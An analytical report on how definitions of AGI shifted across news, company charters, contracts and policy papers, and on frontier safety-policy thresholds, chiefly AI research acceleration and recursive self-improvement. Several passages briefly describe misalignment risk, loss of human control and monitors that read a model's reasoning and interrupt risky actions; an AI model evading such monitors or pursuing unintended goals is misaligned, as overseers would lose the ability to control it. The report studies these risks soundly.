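Most people who have heard of AGI probably heard of it from the news, but few news articles about AI mentioned it when ChatGPT came out. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles about AI published by 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after it. Fifteen articles mentioned AGI before the release and 100 did afterward. Coverage of AI as a whole grew about as fast, from 132 articles a month to 842, so the share that mentioned AGI stayed at about 1.9 percent.

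General news readers were therefore much more likely to come across AGI after ChatGPT, but people who read only about AI were not. The study could have missed a modest change, because with only 15 articles in the first period, the true share might have been from about 1 to 3 percent. Ryazanov and colleagues did not sort the articles by what AGI meant in them, but they remark that the media used the term to distinguish a futuristic superintelligence from everyday AI, a cognitive meaning unrelated to jobs.

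Coverage of AI also became more fearful, though job losses do not seem to have been the main reason. Language about danger appeared in 37.7 percent of the articles before ChatGPT and 44.8 percent after. Two readers separately classified 200 sentences containing such language from each period, and the share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the rise to stories about specific abuses, such as fraud, and to vague warnings about AI's risks. Job losses had already been a regular theme of AI coverage for years, along with bias, war and loss of control.

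*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading American newspapers emphasized everyday uses and current effects of AI over speculative futures. Because layoffs are a current effect and AGI is a speculative future, readers could have read a lot about AI and work without learning what AGI was. They could also have picked up the idea of a general, humanlike AI from stories that never defined it. *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, a study of British news, describes how journalists' choice of sources and comparisons shapes what readers expect, and calls the result "pseudo-artificial general intelligence."

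### Amodei's warning and the definitions around it

The best-known warning about AI and jobs came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told Axios in late May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said his company had no evidence that employers were replacing entry-level workers wholesale. All three men had a commercial interest in what they said, because forecasting mass replacement advertises how capable a product is, while denying it reassures customers and regulators.

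Amodei's forecast had not come true by November 2026, when US unemployment was 4.0 percent, but the longest period he gave runs to 2030. The Stanford payroll study published in August 2025 partly supported the forecast by finding that employment had fallen among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Amodei was not defining AGI, a term he avoids.

In the weeks before this warning, news stories mostly described AGI by its mental ability. Google DeepMind published a safety paper at the start of April 2025, and Google (2025) introduced it by defining AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks." Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) shortened this to "better-than-human level AI." Fortune (2025) covered the paper as a story about danger to humanity, and cited Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who considered AGI too loosely defined for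 rigorous scientific evaluation.

But the press was already describing AGI in terms of jobs in early 2025, when Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reported that developers expected AGI to let computers replace human workers. After Amodei's warning, descriptions based on jobs and on tasks both kept appearing. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, a story about help for displaced workers, described superintelligence as "software that can outperform humans at all kinds of tasks." Franzen's report on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 used the Charter's wording about economically valuable work. These few articles are no substitute for a proper count, but they give no sign that journalists switched from one meaning to the other.

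According to Science News, AGI first meant a computer that could do anything a person could, including making coffee or fixing a car. Because robotics progressed slowly, it says, most people in the field narrowed the definition to tasks done at a computer, and then to the economically valuable ones.

Slow progress in robotics is a good explanation for why many recent definitions leave out manual work. It doesn't explain why people chose paid work as the standard, because earlier definitions based on labor included manual jobs. Nilsson's 2005 list of sample jobs included housekeeping cleaner, and OpenAI's Charter makes no exception for physical work. Science News also dates the term AGI to the mid-20th century, about 50 years before its first known use.

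### Laws and official documents

Official documents have tended to define AGI or superintelligence in cognitive terms, even when their subject was the economy. *Artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, reviewed research on AI's economic effects and defined AGI as AI with human-level intelligence in every task a person can do, a definition it took from the economist Anton Korinek. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program to build AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. The commission described AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain.

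In 2025, US Senator Josh Hawley sponsored bills on both advanced AI and layoffs caused by AI. He and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing of advanced AI. Their bill defined "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognitive performance across most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. He and Mark Warner proposed requiring large employers to report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. That bill needs no definition of AGI, because officials would only count layoffs. Hawley was plainly worried about jobs, but he and Blumenthal defined the most advanced AI in terms of cognition and self-improvement.

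Brookings lists several proposals for dealing with job loss that officeholders, candidates and others made in 2026: more generous unemployment insurance, taxes on companies' use of AI, and public funds that would give everyone a share of the wealth AI creates. These also depend on what happens to workers or how much companies use AI, so none requires anyone to decide whether AGI has arrived.

### The companies' economic policy papers

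OpenAI's approach to politicians in 2026 is the clearest case of public worry influencing what a company published. Jones (2026), in *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*, reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, based a set of proposals in January on questions candidates had been asking. The proposals included free access to basic AI tools and a national tracker of productivity gains from technology.

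A 13-page OpenAI paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which discussed "superintelligence," followed in April. It proposed a four-day week, payments to citizens from AI-driven growth and a safety net that would expand automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). One critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out," but thought the paper deserved to be taken seriously by governments because governments were behind on policy.

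When OpenAI wrote about workers, it distanced AGI from replacing them. If worry about jobs had led the company to define AGI by labor, it should have used that definition there. In a workforce plan from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that jobs are "more than a set of static tasks" and that making AGI benefit everyone did not mean removing people. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) mentioned AGI only in stating its mission. In the section on safety, it asked the US government to monitor progress toward recursive self-improvement. In a separate section on employment, it asked for training, portable benefits and changes to the tax system.

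Anthropic came closest to the labor definition, but without calling the result AGI. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) warned that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor." An earlier set of ideas from Anthropic had already matched policies to the severity of job losses, and the new framework attached figures to them:

| US unemployment | Main responses Anthropic proposed |
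|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that retain workers |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, retraining, and rules or incentives to slow displacement at all firms |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, with new taxes and universal basic income as candidates for study |

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate as the main trigger because it is "widely understood, regularly measured," and reflects the health of the labor market. With unemployment at 4.0 percent, only the first row would apply, regardless of any announcement about AGI. The 10 to 20 percent unemployment that Amodei had warned of would begin in the second row. Anthropic acknowledges that the framework may not capture workers who keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse, so governments should also watch wages and the share of adults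 in the workforce.

Amodei's own wording did not change. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he still used "powerful AI" and the "country of geniuses in a datacenter." He announced the jobs framework alongside a separate proposal to test advanced models for safety and block dangerous ones, much as aviation regulators do with aircraft.

Google DeepMind moved furthest toward treating AGI as an economic subject. In January 2026 it advertised for a Chief AGI Economist and called the economy one of the "most critical and least understood" questions about a world after AGI, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026). Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, assessed 11 policies for managing disruption from AGI. A research paper with the same title compared 24 policies and recommended starting with a negative income tax, under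 which the government pays people whose income falls below a set level. The paper says that developing AGI could displace human labor.

### Critics who say the term was redefined

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, thinks they replaced a definition of AGI based on intelligence with economic ones. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, he gives the definition he wrote in May 2023, an intelligence that is "flexible and general" and at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who had popularized the term AGI, approved his definition. Marcus calls the Charter's wording "economic redefinition, v1" and the $100 billion test v2, and he ridicules the test by pointing out that the iPhone would have passed it long ago.

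OpenAI published the Charter, with its labor wording, in April 2018, so Marcus is wrong to treat that wording as part of a drift that began in 2023. He writes that OpenAI still had a reasonable definition in February 2023, "generally smarter than humans," and that there has been "mission creep ever since." His stronger objection is that, as with Nilsson's test, a collection of specialized programs could qualify without any of them being generally intelligent. Still, work is hard to keep out of a test for AGI. The tests that Marcus and Ernest Davis proposed for a bet with Elon Musk included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

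The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender do not think AGI ever had a clear meaning. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial arrangements of the people offering them. In their view, the promise of AGI makes present problems seem not worth solving, since a future machine will supposedly handle them. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has said that AGI will solve climate change, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects AI to "crash wages" but make goods almost free. Hanna and Bender call this "a cover for abandoning the current social contract." The AI Now Institute similarly argues that enthusiasts and people who warn of extinction both help sustain the vision of an all-powerful AI.

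Their suspicion has some support, because OpenAI and Microsoft kept their definition private while billions of dollars depended on it. Aguilera Briones argues more carefully that a definition from someone who profits by it may be correct but is not independent, just as a safety standard written by the regulated company would not be. Hanna and Bender are less convincing when they describe chatbots as programs that are good only at predicting words. AI systems have since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, though a label can serve its users' interests even when the technology is as powerful as they say.

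George Musser's September 2026 account has elements of both critiques but reaches a different conclusion. Musser describes AGI as the term of a small group of researchers who kept working on thinking machines when the idea was unfashionable, until business leaders "co-opted the term." Earlier researchers had responded to each advance by moving the boundary between machines and people to keep the two apart. AI companies, Musser writes, have been trying to erase that boundary. But the newer meanings he reports, superhuman intelligence and consciousness, are further from paid work than the original meaning.

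### Five explanations compared

No one explanation covers all the documents. The need for something measurable best explains the labor wording, and contracts explain the profit test. The recent wish to drop the term fits the idea that a vague goal causes more trouble as it gets closer. Worry about jobs mainly affected policy papers, and the evidence that companies created that worry is suggestive at best.

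| Date | Event | Wording | What it suggests about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2013 | Nilsson's test and Müller and Bostrom's survey | Jobs and professions | Need for measurement |
| April 2018 | OpenAI's Charter | Most economically valuable work | Came before the rise in worry that Gallup measured |
| 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft revise their contract | About $100 billion in profit | Contracts and investors |
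| April 2025 | Google DeepMind's safety paper | Most cognitive tasks | No general move to labor |
| May 2025 | Amodei's warning | Half of entry-level office jobs | Companies may feed worry |
| August 2025 | Altman calls AGI "not a super useful term" | Work keeps changing | Nearness exposes ambiguity |
| April 2026 | AGI clause ends | Dates and a payment cap | Contracts and need for measurement |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's framework | General substitute for human labor | Worry shapes policy, not the definition of AGI |
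| October 2026 | Imas, Koh and Legg's thresholds | Effects on the economy | Need for a better measure |

If fear for jobs changed the definition of AGI, labor wording should have spread after public worry rose between 2021 and 2023, and the people who adopted it should have mentioned that fear. The two labor tests of late 2025 partly fit this pattern, though their makers did not offer them as definitions of AGI. OpenAI's Charter predates that rise in worry, and the company's later papers on workers omit the definition. Research-based goals also continued after ChatGPT's release. Sarma and colleagues mention FutureHouse, a nonprofit founded in 2023 that aims to build an "AI Scientist" able to generate hypotheses and direct experiments.

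The thresholds that Imas, Koh and Legg proposed in October 2026 are the best recent candidate for a definition influenced by public worry about jobs, because Legg had earlier helped define intelligence without mentioning the economy. But Imas gives a reason that has little to do with layoffs. AI agents had improved exponentially while the wider economy seemed "almost remarkably unchanged," and the three wanted to know why, which led them to an economic definition.

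If contracts and investors drove the shift, definitions should change when deals do, and in ways that suit the parties. The AGI clause fits this almost perfectly. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds that a profit condition may reward "postponement, increased ambiguity around capabilities or definitional drift." It also fits that Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" about four months after the clause ended, when such a statement no longer threatened Microsoft's rights, though the new model's abilities would explain the timing too. But Nilsson, Müller and Bostrom had no investors to please, and the only evidence that contracts or investors shaped the Charter is that OpenAI was trying to raise money at the time.

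If the definition changed because people needed something measurable, the labor wording should have appeared first among those who had to measure something, with vagueness as their stated reason, and it did. Müller and Bostrom said explicitly that they found "human-level intelligence" elusive. According to *Pathways to AGI*, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann prefers "transformative AI" to AGI and would measure it with an "Economic Turing Test," in which an employer decides whether to hire a worker without knowing whether it is a person or a machine.

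Measurement explains less about recent years, because work has also turned out to be hard to measure. In August 2025 Altman told CNBC that one definition of AGI was a system that could do "a significant amount of the work in the world," but objected that the nature of work keeps changing (Newsio 2025). His objection is close to Togelius's argument, and he heads the company that made the labor definition famous. In 2026, people who needed a number generally used one directly, such as a payment cap or the unemployment rate.

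In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving suggested that the term AGI becomes too vague as AGI gets nearer. He compared it to driving to the Bay Area. The name of the region is enough for a driver leaving New York, but a driver who is almost there has to know whether the destination is San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose. Toner makes the same point with her cloud analogy. She lists serious claims, made in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, that AGI had arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away.

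If definitions are changing because AGI is getting closer, they should diverge as AI improves, and people should start replacing the term with specific milestones. That describes 2025 and 2026 well. It also explains how Marcus could see a move toward money while Musser heard about superhuman minds, but not why OpenAI chose a definition based on labor in 2018, when AGI was still a long way off. The disagreement is old. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* notes that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Aguilera Briones argues that more evidence of what AI can do will not settle the dispute by itself, because calling something intelligent is partly a value judgment. If so, the disagreement matters more as AGI gets closer.

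**Companies feeding the worry.** The last possibility is that the influence ran the other way, and companies made people afraid by defining AGI as a replacement for workers or by warning that AI would replace them. The definition alone had no visible effect, since Gallup found no clear rise in workers' fear of becoming obsolete between 2018 and 2021. Most people had probably never seen it, as even after ChatGPT only about one AI article in 50 mentioned AGI.

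Warnings about jobs reached far more people and are a more likely cause. But Gallup's figure was no higher in August 2025, about three months after Amodei's interview, than it had been in 2023. It jumped over the following year, after many more warnings had appeared and AI agents had become much more capable. The increase since 2021 came almost entirely from college graduates, who were the most likely to hold the office jobs Amodei was talking about. They were also well placed to see for themselves what the new systems could do.

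## The capability thresholds that safety policies use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each promised stronger safeguards for models that reach certain dangerous abilities. None of their safety policies uses AGI or the share of jobs that AI can do as a trigger. One of the abilities they watch for is AI research, so OpenAI's safety policy gives a prominent place to self-improvement, which the company's Charter leaves out of its definition of AGI.

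METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. A typical policy names an ability, sets a level at which it becomes dangerous, describes how the company will test for it, and lists the safeguards a model needs at that level. For example, a policy on biological weapons might set the level at giving real help to someone with little training. The company might test this by comparing how well novices plan the work with and without the model. If they do better with it, the company has to block dangerous requests and protect the model from theft before releasing it.

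GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the earliest policy, Anthropic's from 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In the February 2026 rewrite, that commitment is no longer unconditional, and Anthropic relies more on published risk reports and outside reviewers. But company policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so their thresholds now have far more practical force than any definition of AGI.

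### What the three companies watch for

The table summarizes the thresholds. OpenAI's come from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. The Google DeepMind column uses the September 2025 wording.

| Ability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
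|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices make a known threat. Critical: helps experts make a highly dangerous new one, or makes one without human help | Helps people with basic technical training make known weapons, or expert teams make new ones | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
| Cyberattack | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | No formal threshold as of May 2025, when the policy listed the subject as under investigation | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
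| AI research | High: is as useful as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: is a superhuman research scientist, or cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024 | Progress is twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | Progress is substantially faster than in the past, or AI can do all the work of any Google AI research team at similar cost |

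The companies revise these documents often. Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and the latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect that July. In April, Google merged the sections of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on AI research and on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind (2025) says the update also added "tracked" levels alongside the critical ones. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the result an improvement but objects that it still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

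Some of the thresholds for AI research resemble labor-based definitions of AGI but cover only one occupation. Google DeepMind's threshold is whether AI can do a research team's work at a similar cost, which is much the same test that surveys of experts apply to every job. A system could meet it without being able to do a company's bookkeeping. OpenAI's other policy document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mentions AGI in stating the company's mission, but its risk tiers cover cyberattack, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic's unemployment triggers are in its economic policy framework and do not affect the security around its models.

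The thresholds also have some of the vagueness of the Charter's "most." "Substantially faster" has no number, and two companies that do use numbers set them far apart. If a generation of progress took 20 weeks in 2024, a company that cut it to 10 weeks would roughly meet Anthropic's standard of doubling the pace, but OpenAI's Critical level would require 4 weeks.

### Astra's cybersecurity rating

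On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

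OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert opinion, and announced it the next day. "Cannot rule out" is a low standard of proof, but a sensible one for a safeguard, because waiting for certainty would mean running a dangerous model without protection. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, and set up monitors to read the model's written reasoning and interrupt risky actions. On August 18 it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

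When OpenAI released Astra in September, it rated the model Critical and therefore limited access to its most advanced abilities. Brockman's remark about the "AGI era" the same day did not lead to any limits on access.

The restrictions slowed work on Astra more than they slowed OpenAI's research overall. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that computing power for Astra-class models in the training work it analyzed fell by 59.2 percent in the week after August 7. Computing power for its other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. A threshold that applies to one model can therefore leave the overall pace of research almost unchanged. This matters much more if the danger is the pace itself than if it is what this one model could do to a power grid.

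### Why faster AI research is a danger sign

An AI system that is good at AI research has not hurt anyone by being good at it. Companies treat the ability as dangerous because of what could follow:

1. AI does part of the work of AI research, so the research goes faster.
2. Faster research produces a better AI system sooner.
3. The better system does more of the research, and speeds it up again.
4. Testers, companies and governments have less time between one generation and the next to find problems and fix them.

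I. J. Good made the first three steps in 1965. The fourth explains why the idea belongs in a safety policy. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build each generation of models and outside testers need three months to examine one. That leaves nine months to fix problems before the next generation arrives. If research becomes four times as fast, the next generation is ready on the day the tests end. Even if everyone is as careful as before, any problem the testers found may already be in the new models.

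METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict that many years of progress at the current rate could fit into months. Safety research might speed up too, and OpenAI cites this as a reason to build an automated researcher. But OpenAI writes that it cannot assume safety will keep pace, that more capable systems can be harder to monitor, and that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

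These abilities are also becoming harder to measure, according to METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). That weakens the tests every threshold depends on.

### The bottleneck objection

The third step, in which the better system speeds up research again, is the most doubtful. Researchers have to test their ideas for training models, and experiments take time and a great deal of computing power. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four for writing code and six for running experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.4 weeks, so it is only about 1.6 times as fast. OpenAI partly accepts this objection. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort, and computing power to become a more important limit as other obstacles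 shrink.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate how much other work limits the gains from faster coding. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers had spent half their time coding, and every unit of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code, because the other work would fill the whole day. The eightfold increase therefore does not fit the strictest version of the bottleneck objection. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone at least doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers.

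This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI writes long-winded code, or people use AI to try out weaker ideas, eight times the code could produce much less than twice the research. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Kwa's note described a similar result in product development, where a team could test more ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Kwa says others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

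Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the speed of progress to how much AI must be helping researchers. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and how efficiently the training methods use that power. If each contributes 1 unit of progress a year, the total is 2. To double the total to 4 with no change in the growth of computing power, better methods have to contribute 3, so they must improve three times as fast.

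Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is

$$\text{rate} = \sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

and tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times the labor. Cotra allows for uncertainty with a range of about four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when people find them faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

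By the same formula, ten times the labor makes the discovery of methods only about 3.2 times as fast, and overall progress about twice as fast. On these assumptions, limited computing power weakens the feedback but does not stop it. Doubling the pace of progress again would take a much larger increase in labor still. People who expect an explosion and people who expect a steady climb disagree mainly about whether AI can supply that labor. Cotra takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, and calculates that a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

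### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most thorough outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, including results for unreleased models.

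The main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are. Only the first would make the result less impressive, and the published evidence is not enough to tell which is right.

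METR is less sure of its guess that about 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from AI than of the estimate of the speed. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. That fits an earlier study by Epoch AI. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new training method can speed up progress for a while even if people invented it without help from AI.

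Readers also have to take much of METR's case on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers." METR could state its main conclusions about risk and say where it had relied on redacted material. It found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The best evidence on the main objection to the feedback argument is therefore not public.

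In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its claims about automated research. A survey of how staff used the models had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned another figure from staff for a similar reason. Taken literally, the figure would mean that Anthropic was as well off as if its technical employees did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings.

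In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the unredacted report that METR read gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

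According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold if it *observes or expects* progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI. On November 6, Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought Anthropic had already met both conditions. In its filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on expected progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

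The word "expect" makes the threshold much more useful as a warning. The estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can tell from observation alone whether Anthropic is above or below 2, and another generation or two of models would exist before there was enough data to tell. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. Misleading investors is illegal, which is some reason to believe the statement, though news of rapid progress also helps a company sell shares.

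### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported

OpenAI measures the work its agents do instead of how fast its models improve. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI counted an agent-workday as eight hours of agents' running time, some of which produces nothing useful, though Kahn reported the figure as three days of research output.

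OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded, and included only tasks with a clear outcome. Over the previous six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power. Very little of what the agents wrote was research planning.

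OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed without help 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the rate was 79 percent for checking on training runs, while agents failed on 75 percent of the tasks that involved writing code for running finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about four times as much as in mid-August, and the heaviest users reached $23,000.

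The 46 percent is hard to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate. If they hand over only what they think an agent can do, the figure overstates the agents' ability. If they give better agents harder work, it understates the improvement. It also covers tasks of a few hours, while people still decide what to study next, the responsibility that would matter most for step three. Doubling in seven months is still fast progress however the figure is interpreted, and unlike METR's index, it concerns real work.

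Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal index of model ability rose at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

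These statements can be reconciled. If new ideas get harder to find, a laboratory might need a lot of help from AI just to keep its old pace. AI would then be a major factor in progress even though progress was no faster than before. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using the term loosely, for any use of AI in building AI. This matters for Google DeepMind's policy because one of its thresholds requires progress to speed up substantially. The October evidence suggests that the company had not reached that threshold. An interview is weaker evidence than an index, but the company produced both, and METR has not published a comparable study of Google.

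### Whether the idea moved

The idea of self-improvement remained in the field. When OpenAI published its September report, the programmer Willison (2026) joked that recursive self-improvement was "their new AGI." OpenAI wants the law to require AI developers to publicly track their progress toward self-improvement. It describes automated AI research as an aim in its June plan and as a hazard in its safety policy.

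It is less accurate to say that self-improvement moved from the definition of AGI into the policies, because the common definition mostly did not include it in the first place. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, more than five years after it had defined AGI by paid work, so the labor wording did not displace self-improvement.

People once assumed that self-improvement would follow AGI. Companies now try to measure it separately, so people can ask how fast research is going without settling what AGI means. The reason given in the policies for watching this ability has nothing to do with employment. OpenAI's framework lists self-improvement because it could make AI systems harder for people to control.

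## Which definitions give warning of catastrophic risk

People can use a definition of AGI to judge whether a company has reached its goal or to decide when to take precautions. Judging a company's success late does little harm, but even an accurate warning of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control is worthless if it comes too late to act on.

Five questions test how well a definition would work as a warning:

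1. Would it trigger before the danger, with enough time left to act?
2. Which dangers would it miss?
3. How often would it raise a false alarm?
4. Can anyone measure whether a system meets it?
5. Can someone with a stake in the answer bend it?

False alarms matter least when precautions cost much less than the harm they might prevent. If extra safeguards cost $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the safeguards are worth buying whenever they have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing one. But people may ignore warnings after repeated false alarms, so a threshold that every new model crosses is not much use.

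OpenAI's handling of Astra gives some idea of how much warning time is enough. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company slowed work on the model on August 7, 2026. It released Astra 27 days later. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it strengthened the model's refusals and its monitoring in the meantime, and did not restart one large training run until August 28. A legislature starting from nothing would need far longer, because OpenAI already had a policy, a staff and earlier safeguards to build on.

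### Why a good verdict can be a bad warning

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones rated prominent AGI definitions as low, partial or high on each of five criteria. The definition in OpenAI's Charter got "partial" on all five.

| Criterion | What a high score requires | Why the Charter got only "partial" |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | A test whose result others could reproduce | It is hard to show that AI could do a job before anyone gives it the job |
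| Generality | Breadth across very different fields, fixed in advance | Whoever applies the definition picks the occupations |
| Autonomy | A clear statement of whether the system must act on its own | "Highly autonomous" comes with no condition that anyone could check |
| Standard of comparison | A precise statement of whom or what the system must match | It names human workers, but not how skilled they are or at what cost and quality |
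| Stability | A rule whose meaning stays comparable over time | Nothing specifies how to reinterpret the list of jobs as work changes |

Two definitions tied for the best ratings, with three highs and two partials each. One is the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The other, by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills it was not prepared for. The loose definition of AGI as anything better than people at most cognitive tasks had the worst ratings, with one partial and four lows, because whoever claims AGI can choose both the tasks and the people it is compared with.

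Aguilera Briones also recorded who controls each definition, but did not score this. OpenAI wrote the Charter's definition and can revise it internally, and nobody is responsible for certifying that a system meets it. The company could gain from declaring AGI, which helps it raise money, or from denying it, which helps it avoid regulation.

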